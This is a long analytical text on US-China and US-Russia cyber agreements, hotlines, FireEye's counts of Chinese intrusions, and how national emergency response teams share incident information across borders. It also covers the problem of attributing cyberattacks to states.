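China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that the cyber hotline was running, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records that the ministers, at their third meeting on 7 December, welcomed the hotline's launch and decided to "continue to use" it, with routine reviews. That wording implies that somebody had already used the line, if only for the planned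 test, but the summary gives no test result, number of calls or incident. On the public evidence, the two governments built the hotline and probably tested it, but there is no confirmed case of either using it in a real dispute.

More work seems to have gone through the ordinary channel for requests. By the December meeting, the two sides had a "Status Report on U.S./China Cybercrime Cases" to judge how well they were cooperating. They planned to focus on hacking and online fraud and to continue working on child pornography cases. Chua also mentions joint action against some botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and fake websites. Governments find it easiest to cooperate on crimes like these because neither usually suspects the other of committing them.

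The ministers also recommended in December that the dialogue meet once a year, although the presidents had promised two meetings a year. The senior experts' group on norms met only once, in May 2016.

### Counting the intrusions

The best evidence on whether China kept its promise not to steal comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security company that owned Mandiant. FireEye reviewed activity between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It counted a compromise each time a group entered a victim's network from outside, and found 182 compromises in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, for a total of 262.

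FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye's analysts recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of over 90 per cent.

These figures cover only the intrusions that FireEye's products and investigators came across, mainly among its own customers. The company thought this gave a reasonable picture but admitted that its view might vary by region. The figures for the last few months are also likely to be too low, because victims often discover an intruder long after the break-in.

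A more basic difficulty is that FireEye counted break-ins, and even a perfect count would not show how many broke the agreement, which prohibits only theft for commercial advantage. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company and packed it into files, probably to steal it. Such technology has military and commercial uses, and FireEye found these cases hard to classify without knowing what the thieves did with the data.

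Chua reanalyzed FireEye's figures in 2017 and added data from Hackmageddon, a website that lists publicly reported attacks. He concluded that the agreement "accelerated and stabilized" a decline already under way, but was probably not a turning point. After September 2015 the numbers fell faster and varied less from month to month.

The lower variation is weak evidence of a Chinese decision, because small counts vary less than large ones, whatever caused the decline. If intrusions happened independently of one another, a monthly count averaging 60 would typically vary by about eight in either direction (the square root of 60), and one averaging five by only about two. The faster decline is also open to question, because NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, a report on the same FireEye study, puts the most dramatic drop in the summer before the agreement.

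Chua also scored attacks using criteria that lawyers normally apply to decide whether a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, such as severity, directness and invasiveness. He found that Chinese attacks were becoming less damaging by this measure, but also that they were shifting from military towards civilian targets, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to steal companies' secrets.

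### Why the numbers fell

Analysts have offered at least five explanations for the decline: the agreement itself, the indictments and the threat of sanctions, Xi's reorganisation of the army, a move to stealthier methods, and a move to targets in other countries. The order of events helps to distinguish between them.

| Date | Event | Intrusions in FireEye's data |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | | More than 70 in the month |
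| May 2014 | US charges five army officers | Decline begins around the middle of the year |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order | Decline continues |
| Summer 2015 | Press reports of coming sanctions | Steepest drop |
| September 2015 | Xi and Obama announce the agreement | Decline more than a year old |
| December 2015 | China puts its military cyber units under a new command | Decline continues |
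| May 2016 | | Fewer than five in the month |

The decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. It may have kept the numbers low, since a Chinese official who approved a theft after September 2015 risked embarrassing Xi personally. FireEye treated the agreement as one in a series of changes that had been going on for years.

The timing of the decline fits American pressure better than it fits the agreement. The decline began soon after the indictments, and the steepest drop came while the press was reporting that sanctions were near. Chua reproduces a graph by the security researcher Matt Tait that marks American measures on FireEye's data, and the main turns in the curve coincide with those measures. This does not prove that the pressure caused the decline, because several things were happening in China at the same time. The pressure and the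 agreement are also not really competing explanations, because China negotiated the agreement under the threat of sanctions.

The army's new command, the Strategic Support Force, came too late to explain the start of the decline in intrusions. But Xi had been campaigning against corruption since 2012, and officers who hacked for private profit were an obvious target. If Lewis was right about these officers, discipline alone could have prevented many intrusions, especially the careless ones that a company like FireEye notices most easily. China-US Focus' *The China-US Cyber Spying Deal* (2016) adds that Xi reportedly used the agreement to push these reforms. If so, the agreement helped bring about a change he already wanted.

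The move to stealthier methods is harder to test, because a successful move would look the same as restraint. John Costello, whose testimony to Congress Chua cites, thought that China was replacing many overlapping attacks with a more centralised and sophisticated effort. Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official, put the logic this way: "You don’t have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". FireEye described the remaining threat as more focused and calculated, but it found no coordinated change of tactics across the groups it followed. One of those groups used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016.

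Some groups changed their targets. One that had broken into several American organisations appears to have stopped doing so after 2014, and went on to attack victims in Taiwan, India and Japan. According to Segal, the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. Such shifts can explain part of the fall in the United States, but they cannot easily explain all of it, because FireEye's declining total also includes victims in Taiwan, India and Japan.

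Pressure and the army's internal reforms probably explain most of the decline, and the agreement probably explains some of its persistence. It is impossible to tell how much of the remaining decline was due to stealthier intrusions, because the counts include only intrusions that were detected.

### How long the restraint lasted

Early signs of compliance were poor. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* notes that security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical companies three weeks after the summit. Stronger evidence came in November 2017, when American prosecutors charged three hackers from Boyusec, a supposed internet security firm in Guangzhou, with breaking into three companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers*, they took information containing trade secrets from one victim between December 2015 and March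 2016. If that is correct, the theft began in the month of the first ministerial meeting. It broke the agreement only if the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported the firm.

Most observers nevertheless thought for some time that the agreement was working. Shortly before the Boyusec charges, Segal (2017) wrote in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* that the news had been good until the previous month. He added that Chinese hackers now seemed to be targeting technologies with both military and civilian uses, and that the American side at a meeting of officials and scholars had warned of "backsliding". As late as July 2018, Lewis said that "most people think it's holding" (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*).

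By then the US government had officially taken the opposite view. In March 2018 a presidential memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) stated that China conducted and supported theft from the networks of American companies. It also called for action on tariffs, so the administration had a reason to put its case strongly. In November the US Trade Representative found that the thefts had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March. As an example of the evidence, FreightWaves' *USTR* cites a security company's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply.

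The United States directly accused China of breaching the agreement in December 2018, when prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10, who they said had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The group had attacked companies that run computer systems for other businesses. One such intrusion can give access to many clients, which is another reason not to assume that fewer intrusions mean less theft. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged activity "violates the commitment" China made in 2015 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Thirteen other countries joined the accusation or expressed concern.

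Segal considers it clear that Chinese commercial espionage had returned by 2018, and offers two explanations for the pause. The first is that China never meant to stop. It may have been moving the work from the army to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security anyway, and used the agreement to gain diplomatic credit for the lull. The second is that China kept its promise until the Trump administration's tariffs and restrictions on Chinese companies left it with little to gain from doing so. The Boyusec charges support the first explanation, because the alleged theft came a year before Trump took office, but a case involving one firm is not enough to settle the question.

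The promise of restraint therefore had limited and temporary success. Visible intrusions fell sharply and seem to have stayed low for about two years, though the agreement was probably not the main cause. The theft never stopped completely, and by the end of 2018 the United States was publicly accusing China of breaking its promise.

### The 2017 dialogue and its end

The channel for requests continued under President Trump. He and Xi met in Florida in April 2017 and agreed on four new dialogues, one of which took over the work of the old ministerial meetings. At its first session, on 4 October 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke represented the United States, and Guo again represented China.

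The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* records that both governments reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, including the ban on commercial theft, and declared that all documents from the three earlier meetings remained valid. They intended to "maintain and make full use of" the hotline for urgent problems from significant incidents. But cybersecurity now shared the agenda with the return of deported migrants, the drug trade and fugitives. The text gave no date for the next round, only the hope that progress would "make possible another Dialogue in 2018".

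The best-documented test of the channel in a case of suspected commercial spying came the same month. A grand jury had reportedly indicted the three Boyusec hackers in September, but prosecutors kept the indictment secret. In October the Justice Department asked China for help in investigating the firm and stopping its activities. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the department had "used the established mechanism" as part of the new dialogue and had "received no meaningful response" (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*). Prosecutors made the charges public in late November.

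The two presidents had set up the procedure for cases like this one. The United States had a named suspect and made its request in connection with a ministerial meeting. It waited less than two months before publishing the charges, which is not long for a criminal investigation, and the complaint about China's response comes from the American side. Still, the two countries had agreed to give timely answers and updates, and by the American account China gave nothing useful. The spokesperson's statement does not mention the hotline, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to call a minister when no useful answer came.

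Cooperation had gone better where China could treat a case as ordinary crime. It reportedly arrested hackers over the OPM break-in shortly before the September 2015 summit, and in December it described the theft as a crime with no state involvement. A year later Guo said that the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). The joint summaries do not give the number of requests and answers, so there is no later figure to compare with 2013, when there were two answers to eleven requests. The two governments used the channel, but it failed in the one suspected case of commercial spying whose outcome is public.

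The 2018 round seems never to have taken place, and the dialogue lapsed without a formal end. That year the U.S. Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. One of its goals was to get better Chinese responses to requests for legal assistance. In 2022 Segal again recommended a direct dialogue with Beijing, this time about military doctrine and operations in cyberspace, which China had kept out of the 2015 agreement.

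## How national emergency teams exchange incident information

National CERTs in different countries send each other lists of infected machines and samples of malware, and ask each other to shut down servers, usually without a treaty and often without any written agreement. These exchanges are far less formal than the channel between Washington and Beijing, which needed a presidential summit to create it and ministers to oversee it.

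### One case from start to finish

Suppose thousands of computers send so much traffic to a Lisbon bank's website that customers cannot reach it. Portugal's national CERT finds from the logs that about 300 of the machines are in South Korea. Malware has made them part of a botnet, probably without their owners' knowledge, and they are controlled by a server that also seems to be in South Korea.

The Portuguese team has no power over a computer in Busan, so it has to find somebody who does. Membership bodies keep directories for this purpose. An entry in the directory of TF-CSIRT, an association of teams that began in Europe, lists the networks a team covers, its emergency telephone number, working hours, time zone and accreditation status. South Korea's contact for foreign teams is KrCERT/CC, according to *KRSeries* (2019), an article from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses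 in the Asia-Pacific region. KrCERT/CC's parent agency also manages Korea's internet addresses, which should make it easier to find out who runs each infected network.

Some countries have no national emergency team to contact about an incident. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a December 2025 brief by Dominioni and Hinkel for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists about 145 states that had a national team in August 2025. It puts the share at 96 per cent of states in Europe and 87 per cent in Asia, but only 59 per cent in Africa and 43 per cent in Oceania. A sender who finds no national team can contact the internet provider directly or, in Africa, turn to AfricaCERT, a regional body that sometimes acts as a team of last resort.

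To act on the Portuguese team's message, KrCERT/CC needs the addresses of the infected machines, the times at which they attacked, the address of the control server and, if the Portuguese have it, the fingerprint of the malware. It does not need the bank's name, its customers' data or a plan of its network, and a careful sender leaves these out because the bank asked for help and did not agree to make the attack public. The sender also leaves out any guess about who built the botnet, since the Koreans do not need one and might take it as an accusation.

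Omitting details makes an incident report less useful. Morgus and colleagues point out that technical traces alone often lack the context a recipient needs to understand the threat. If KrCERT/CC does not know that the target was a bank, it has no reason to warn Korean banks. The Portuguese team can avoid this problem by describing the victim as "a financial company".

Finally, the sender marks the message with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which shows how widely the recipient may share the contents. A British government centre for protecting critical infrastructure created the protocol in 1999, according to SecurityWeek, and FIRST, the worldwide forum of response teams, now maintains it. The current version dates from August 2022. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, the two main changes were that CLEAR replaced the older label WHITE and AMBER gained a stricter variant.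 The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may see the information | What it would mean in the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The analyst in Seoul could not tell an internet provider, or even a colleague |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | KrCERT/CC could study the addresses but could not pass them to the providers |
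| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | KrCERT/CC could give each provider the addresses on its own network |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but no public channels | KrCERT/CC could send the list to other security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | KrCERT/CC could publish the list, and the botnet's operators could read it |

The AMBER label fits best. For a national team, the "clients" include everyone it serves, so KrCERT/CC could share the list with the Korean internet providers without asking the Portuguese team. If the control server turned out to be in China, KrCERT/CC would need the Portuguese team's explicit permission before sending the list to the Chinese team. The Portuguese team puts the label in the subject line and again directly before the information, and it can add other restrictions.

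The Traffic Light Protocol's labels are not legally binding. FIRST describes the protocol as a simple scheme for showing with whom information can be shared, not a formal classification system. If a sender discovers that a recipient has ignored a label, its only practical remedy is to stop sending that recipient information.

The message ends with a request, usually for a takedown or for data. For a takedown, KrCERT/CC could use a method it has operated since 2005 (ITU, 2011). Infected machines often find their control server by looking up a domain name. Korean internet providers change the answer to that lookup so that the machines contact a harmless server run by KrCERT/CC's parent agency. The machines then receive no commands and stay dormant. By September 2010, about 60 organisations, including the major providers, were using the system.

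The Portuguese may also ask for data, such as a copy of the malware or the control server's records, which could reveal other victims. Requests for data can take longer because the two countries may have different privacy laws and the Korean police may have opened an investigation. Police sometimes prefer to leave an infected machine as it is while they collect evidence, whereas a CERT wants to clean it. KrCERT/CC may also refuse or not reply, and Portugal would have nobody to appeal to.

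### Why teams answer

Serge Droz, a board member of FIRST, said in a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *CSIRTs* (2023) that responders typically work together without contracts or non-disclosure agreements and rely instead on knowing each other. Incidents embarrass the organisations that suffer them, so responders discuss them only with people who will keep quiet. Droz told the session's moderator, Koichiro Komiyama of Japan's JPCERT/CC, that he trusted him with things he would not tell many others, and that this trust had developed over years of meetings. He thought trust was the main reason for responders to meet in person, ahead of training.

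Some pairs of teams put their cooperation in writing. *CERT cooperation and its further facilitation by relevant stakeholders*, a 2006 study by ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, found that two teams usually build trust over years, for instance by working on a joint project, and then often sign an agreement. Their reasons for signing include shared funds, legal requirements and the exchange of sensitive data. The agreement confirms an existing relationship, whereas diplomats who set up a contact list start with the agreement and hope that a relationship follows.

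Teams also help each other because they expect to deal with each other again. The Portuguese analyst who asks Seoul for help this week may receive a request from Seoul next month, and a team that never answers will find that others stop answering it. The stakes in each exchange are also low, since a team that sends 300 addresses to an unreliable colleague loses very little and can be more careful next time.

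Shared formats let a team act on a message without first working out what the sender meant, because both teams use the same labels and incident categories. Teams can also connect their computers through platforms for exchanging malware data, such as MISP, so that a trace found in one country reaches others automatically.

Emergency teams also exchange information through membership bodies such as FIRST, which in 2023 had nearly 700 member teams from more than 100 countries, with over 5,500 responders. FIRST gives them discussion groups on particular threats and an automated platform for sharing information on malware. Most members come from private companies, which is one difference between FIRST and the bodies that diplomats have built.

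APCERT does similar work for Asia and the Pacific. It grew out of a meeting of teams in Tokyo in 2002 and was officially founded a year later (Yuka, 2016, *APCERT Annual General Meeting & Conference 2016 in Tokyo*). By 2023 it had 33 teams from 24 countries and economies. Most were national CERTs, though companies such as Panasonic also belonged. The members hold a yearly drill in which each team tests its response to an invented incident. More than 35 teams took part in 2023, including some from networks in Africa and the Islamic world.

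APCERT also has a joint project for monitoring internet traffic. When the project shows a sudden rise in a certain kind of traffic, members can tell the affected teams to look for a cause. Komiyama gave the example of a Korean television set-top box that has serious security flaws and is also used in Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore. A country has a selfish reason to take part, because its neighbours own the same insecure devices.

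### What national teams told UNIDIR

The most recent evidence on how well these exchanges work comes from Dominioni and Hinkel's brief. They reviewed the literature, then conducted interviews and open-ended surveys between June and August 2025. Participants came from the national teams of twelve countries: Argentina, the Bahamas, Brazil, Brunei, Canada, Italy, Japan, Mauritius, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa and Sri Lanka. People from FIRST, AfricaCERT and the UN's telecommunications agency also took part.

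The obstacle they stress most is lack of trust, which they found within countries and, more acutely, between them. They attribute it partly to politics. A government may stop its CERT from helping a state whose foreign policy it opposes, or may treat so much as a matter of national security that its technicians can share very little. Staff turnover is a more ordinary cause, because trust that depends on two people having met at a conference is lost when either of them changes jobs.

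Dominioni and Hinkel also found that some teams share only in exchange for something, or answer a request for help only once the incident has started to spread to their own networks. They count this as a failure of cooperation. This behavior is hard to separate from the reciprocity that makes informal exchange work, but it puts small teams at a disadvantage, because a CERT with few staff and old tools has little to trade.

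Teams also face procedural problems. They speak different languages, classify incidents differently and work under different privacy rules. Some answer slowly because they must first consult other agencies at home. Dominioni and Hinkel argue that how well a team works with foreign counterparts depends heavily on how its own government has set it up. They recommend common message templates, a contact person who speaks several languages, and a clear legal statement of what the team does and how its neutral role differs from that of other government bodies.

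They recommend that governments keep CERTs out of politics but also open a line between the CERT and the foreign ministry, two aims that are in tension. In a session described in Digital Watch's *International cooperation between CERTS* (2017), Karsten Geier, then head of cyber policy at the German foreign ministry, suggested a way to reconcile them. He said governments need their own contact points for political questions, and that these should not duplicate the work CERTs do with each other. The foreign ministry can then ask the CERT what happened without using it to deliver complaints.

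The brief is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are. It covers twelve of about 145 teams and leaves out the United States, China and South Korea. It also does not include the number of participants who named each obstacle, or the number of requests, answers or refusals.

### China, Japan and South Korea

The Lisbon case would be easy for the Portuguese and South Korean CERTs because their countries have no serious quarrel. China, Japan and South Korea are a more useful test of what happens when governments distrust each other. They have long-running disputes over territory and history, but their CERTs all belong to APCERT and also have a separate three-way arrangement for handling incidents.

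The three teams have different relationships with their governments. Morgus and colleagues reported in 2015 that JPCERT/CC was formally separate from the Japanese state but got most of its funding from it. China's CNCERT/CC described itself in the same year as a non-governmental technical centre, although an office of the industry ministry headed it. KrCERT/CC belongs to an agency under South Korea's science ministry. So none of the three was formally part of an intelligence service, which may have made it easier for them to work together.

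The best-documented case of one national team helping another dates from July 2009, when attackers flooded South Korean websites, mainly those of government bodies, for several days. The attackers had built a botnet by replacing publicly available software with malware, which infected the computers of people who downloaded it. Kamata (2009), in *海外におけるインターネットセキュリティインシデント概観*, a set of slides on security incidents abroad, says that Japan's JPCERT/CC helped as far as it could, for example by providing information. It already worked with South Korea's KrCERT/CC on incidents, both directly and through APCERT. The attack was so complex that the South Koreans were still discovering new facts later that year, including that the malware had spread by more than one route.

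This exchange took place during a real attack, but it was only a mild test of information sharing between states. Kamata does not mention the Chinese team, and Japan and South Korea are both allies of the United States. JPCERT/CC also had no reason to think that it was helping an opponent or revealing a weakness of its own.

The public record of exchanges involving China consists mostly of meetings. Officials from the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean foreign ministries met online in December 2020 to discuss the state of cyberspace and the effects of COVID-19, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *Director-Generals' Meetings*. Universities and a Chinese research institute have run a yearly experts' dialogue since 2016, and Keio University (2018) records that JPCERT/CC presented its views there in 2018. The three countries' CERTs may have handled many incidents together without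 disclosing them, since such teams rarely publish their casework. But there is no public count of their joint cases, and it is unclear whether CNCERT/CC has ever shut down a server at Japan's request.

APCERT provides somewhat better evidence that rivals can work in the same body. Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau each have an independent team in it, with equal standing. Masae Toyama, who works for APCERT's secretariat at JPCERT/CC, called this arrangement very unusual in present circumstances and said the secretariat takes great care to stay neutral. China objects to Taiwan's separate membership in most organisations of states. China may accept it in APCERT because the members are technical teams, and because a computer in Taipei can be used to attack one in Shanghai regardless of relations between the two governments.

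Membership in a CERT network does not guarantee help in a difficult case. The teams can join drills, exchange traffic data and remove ordinary criminals' botnets without affecting anything their governments want to protect. But a CERT that receives a request about a server its own government is using might lack the authority to act on it, or be afraid to.

### Teams close to spies and police

That problem becomes worse if the CERT belongs to the service that might be behind the attack. In a 2015 report for the think tanks GPPi and New America, Morgus and colleagues argued that a national CERT should not be part of an intelligence or police agency or report directly to one. The report drew on existing literature, an expert workshop and interviews with 67 experts and practitioners.

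A CERT's job can conflict with those of the police and intelligence services. The CERT wants to fix the vulnerability and restore the system, the police want evidence, and an intelligence service may want to watch the intruder or keep the vulnerability for its own use. If they share an office, outsiders cannot be sure which of them will decide what happens to a report.

Many national teams get most of their information from companies, which may worry that reporting an incident will incriminate them. Foreign CERTs may suspect that whatever they send to a national team will end up with intelligence agencies. When they do, they share less, the team they distrust shares less in return, and cooperation breaks down.

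Distrust can also arise when states disagree about what counts as a threat. Morgus and colleagues cite a Russian strategy document that lists the use of technology to violate "public order" among the threats to information security. A foreign team might then fear that the data it sends to Moscow will help the police find a dissident.

They also mention reports from November 2015 that the original CERT at Carnegie Mellon University helped the FBI to identify users of Tor, a browser designed for anonymity. Some in the field thought the centre might lose its reputation as an honest broker. That was speculation, and the 2015 study has no figures on how much information teams withhold from colleagues with ties to the police. Most of its interviews were with people in the United States and Europe. But Dominioni and Hinkel, whose participants came from a wider range of countries, reached a similar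 conclusion ten years later when they listed a team's ties to the defence sector among the causes of distrust.

The Traffic Light Protocol offers little protection when the receiving CERT is part of an intelligence agency. The AMBER+STRICT label restricts information to the recipient's organisation, but FIRST defines an organisation broadly, as a group with formal membership and common policies, so the whole agency could qualify. A sender can forbid the CERT to share a message with the rest of the agency, but cannot check whether the CERT complies.

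Governments have practical reasons for keeping their CERTs inside the state. A state team can have legal powers. Finland's can order telecommunications companies to take corrective action, while many others can only give advice. A state team may also have a steadier budget than one that depends on membership fees or volunteers. Police and intelligence officers have secret information about attackers, which can help a CERT interpret the traces it collects.

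British officials disputed the claim that such ties destroy trust. The United Kingdom's CERT is part of a national centre under GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. At the 2017 session, Gavin Willis, who was responsible for the centre's international relations, warned against generalising about CERTs and said that Britain's had strong relationships with the national teams of neighbouring countries. Nearly all these neighbours are British allies, however, and many also have intelligence ties with Britain. His example is good evidence that friendly governments can accept such a CERT, but it gives no reason to think that the Russian or Chinese team would send it sensitive information.

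A CERT can get most of the practical advantages of belonging to an intelligence service by sitting elsewhere in government. In 2015 Tanzania's team was part of the communications regulator and Uganda's was under the national information technology authority. A parliament can give such a team a budget and the power to issue orders. The team would lose easy access to secret information, which would have to come from another agency, but it could truthfully tell foreign colleagues that it does not work for an intelligence service.

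In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a norm that states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams (CERTs), and should not use their own teams for malicious international activity. The norm leaves basic terms undefined. Morgus and colleagues asked whether it protects every CERT that a government authorises or only national ones, and whether breaking into a team's network without damaging it counts as harm. The norm also has no rule about which body should run a CERT, so an intelligence agency can run one without breaching it, provided the agency does not use the team for attacks.

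### Suspensions from FIRST

Governments can also disrupt cooperation without giving their CERTs any instructions. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department added the Chinese company Huawei to a list of firms that American companies needed permission to do business with. That September, FIRST suspended Huawei's membership on legal advice, because it was unclear whether the information its members share counted as a restricted export of technology (CFR, 2019).

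FIRST was reluctant to suspend Huawei. According to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, its executive director, Chris Gibson, said that "we should all work to limit the impact of sanctions" on responders, and that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part. Huawei nevertheless lost access to the discussion groups and to the automated platform for malware information. The suspension could also make it harder for the company to fix flaws in its products. TechNode (2019) warned that this might put at risk large numbers of users who had no part in the dispute between the two governments.

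Russian teams lost access to similar bodies after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. RU-CERT, which handles incidents for the whole Russian computer community, joined FIRST in 2002. TF-CSIRT's directory now lists its accreditation as suspended. The entry is dated 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began, but gives no reason. A month later the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that FIRST had temporarily suspended its team for industrial systems. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". It did not say what reason FIRST had given, though the timing suggests the war.

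Members in Ukraine and its allies may well have felt less able to speak freely with Russian teams in the room, so keeping those teams could also have damaged trust. But Droz acknowledged in 2023 that sanctions often prevent responders from working together, and that FIRST has no members in certain countries even though the internet still connects to them.

Allies are also building their own networks. Komiyama mentioned efforts within NATO, regular meetings of CERTs from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in which China plays a leading part, and active sharing among the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. These networks can work well for their members, but they are of little use when an incident involves a country outside the network, for example if the CERT in Lisbon finds 300 infected machines in Russia.

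## Disputes over who was responsible

When the CERT in Lisbon traces an attack to machines in Russia, the Portuguese government cannot tell at first whether the Russian state is the attacker or has failed to notice criminals on its territory. Cold War channels between navies seldom had this problem. After two warships nearly collided, both sides knew whose ships they were, and both had reason to explain what had happened. A cyber channel works well in similar cases, such as an accident or a crime that both governments want to stop, but badly when the sender suspects the receiver. A guilty receiver has good reason to deny involvement, and an innocent one will deny it too. The message also alerts a guilty receiver that the victim has found the intrusion, so it can remove its tools before anyone studies them.

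### The evidence behind an accusation

Investigators have to find out which machines the attack came through, who was operating them, and whether a government gave the orders. The victim's records mostly help identify the machines. To identify the operators, investigators compare the malware with code from earlier intrusions and look at the intruders' working hours, mistakes and choice of victims. Linking the operators to a government often depends on secret intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation or an informant.

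Intelligence such as intercepted messages is the most persuasive evidence and the hardest to share. If Washington showed Moscow an intercepted message between two Russian officers, Moscow would learn which line the Americans were listening to and could stop using it. Governments therefore tend to publish their conclusion without their best evidence, and the accused can call the accusation baseless. ORF America, a think tank, argues that governments would make their accusations more credible by giving clear evidence and justifications. They can do this most easily when a security company's forensic work is enough to prove the case.

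Caution also delays accusations. Avril Haines, deputy national security adviser in 2016, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that in the debate over Russian interference in that year's presidential election, officials wanted to publish as much as they could while protecting the government's other interests. They wanted to do so only once the intelligence agencies could speak with confidence, to avoid having to retract anything. On 1 October, five weeks before the vote, the administration still had not decided whether to accuse Russia or who would do it.

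Attackers can make the evidence misleading. Besides false flags, Pleil describes "fourth-party collection", in which one attacker exploits infrastructure that another has set up. Investigators who correctly identify the owner of that infrastructure may accuse the wrong government. States also hire outside groups so they can plausibly deny involvement. In the Boyusec case, naming the hackers and their firm did not settle whether the Chinese government had directed them.

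Holding each state responsible for its own territory does not settle disputes over who was responsible for a cyber incident. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an article in a Columbia University journal, notes that states usually answer for actions that come from within their borders, but that responsibility often works differently in cyberspace. For example, few governments would accept blame for every hijacked home router in their country.

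### What a denial is worth

Suppose the government in the power-company example thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival planted the code. It asks the rival, which denies it. If the rival would certainly deny it whether guilty or innocent, the probability of guilt after the denial is:

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

The denial gives the sender no evidence about who was responsible, because a reply is informative only if a guilty government is more or less likely to give it than an innocent one. The bigger the difference, the more the reply should change the sender's mind. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the calculation works for other replies.

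| Reply | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Belief in guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, certain in either case | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Denial, slightly likelier from the innocent | 95% | 99% | 59% |
| Shutting down the suspicious server | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Arresting a suspect and letting foreign investigators question him | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Handing over server logs that match the victim's records | 5% | 50% | 13% |
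| Refusing to hand over the logs | 95% | 50% | 74% |

Shutting down a server stops the attack from it, but is weak evidence of a rival's innocence if the attacker can easily get another server. It would be stronger evidence if the server were hard to replace or the rival shut down a whole network.

Logs are better evidence because they show who connected to the server and when. A guilty government could forge them, but it would have to guess what the victim already knew. This gives the victim a second reason to withhold some of its evidence, which it can then use to check the logs. A refusal to share logs is harder to interpret, because an innocent government may also refuse, for example to comply with a privacy law or to hide an unrelated spying operation.

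Arresting a hacker is riskier for a guilty government than denying involvement, since the hacker may talk and others may become reluctant to work for the state. But a government can also arrest a scapegoat. After China reportedly arrested people for stealing American personnel records, the Americans could not tell whether they were the culprits without access to the suspects or the evidence against them.

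The result also depends on what the sender believed beforehand. A government that was 95 per cent sure of its rival's guilt would still be about 66 per cent sure after receiving matching logs. A channel is most likely to correct a mistake if it is used early, before the government has made up its mind and said so in public.

### The three US–Russia links of 2013

The United States and Russia had set up channels for this kind of inquiry in June 2013, when Obama and Vladimir Putin met at a summit in Northern Ireland. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the agreement says the two countries wanted to reduce the danger that "a misunderstood cyber incident" would cause a crisis between them. It describes three links, each for a different level of seriousness.

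- CERT exchange: the two countries' emergency teams would regularly send each other technical information about malware that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers: each government could make formal inquiries about incidents of national concern through offices that already exchanged arms-control messages around the clock. The American office is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence.
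- White House–Kremlin line: in a crisis, the US cybersecurity coordinator could speak directly to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line.

The centres were a sensible choice for the middle level because they worked in writing and their staff were used to sending formal messages to a rival, as the centres had been operating since 1988. The two governments also created a working group on cyber threats. Its participants later discussed how to put the measures into practice and, according to the White House, agreed to meet regularly.

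It is unclear how much the two sides used the links in the next three years. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the specialist blog Electrospaces, notes that press reports describing the cyber line as previously unused could mean either that no president had sent a message over it or that nobody had used it at all.

### Warnings before the 2016 election

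The Obama administration had warned Russia several times before it used the cyber line. On 4 August 2016, CIA director John Brennan raised the election interference in a call with Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Obama confronted Putin in person on 5 September, at a summit in Hangzhou. On 7 October, the administration publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body, and for the release of stolen material. The same day, National Security Adviser Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written message in which Obama threatened serious economic consequences.

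The Russians denied everything, and Bortnikov also accused the United States of interfering in Russian elections. Putin's answer to the written message reached Rice about a week later. She told the Senate Intelligence Committee that its only notable feature was a reminder that Russia was still a nuclear power.

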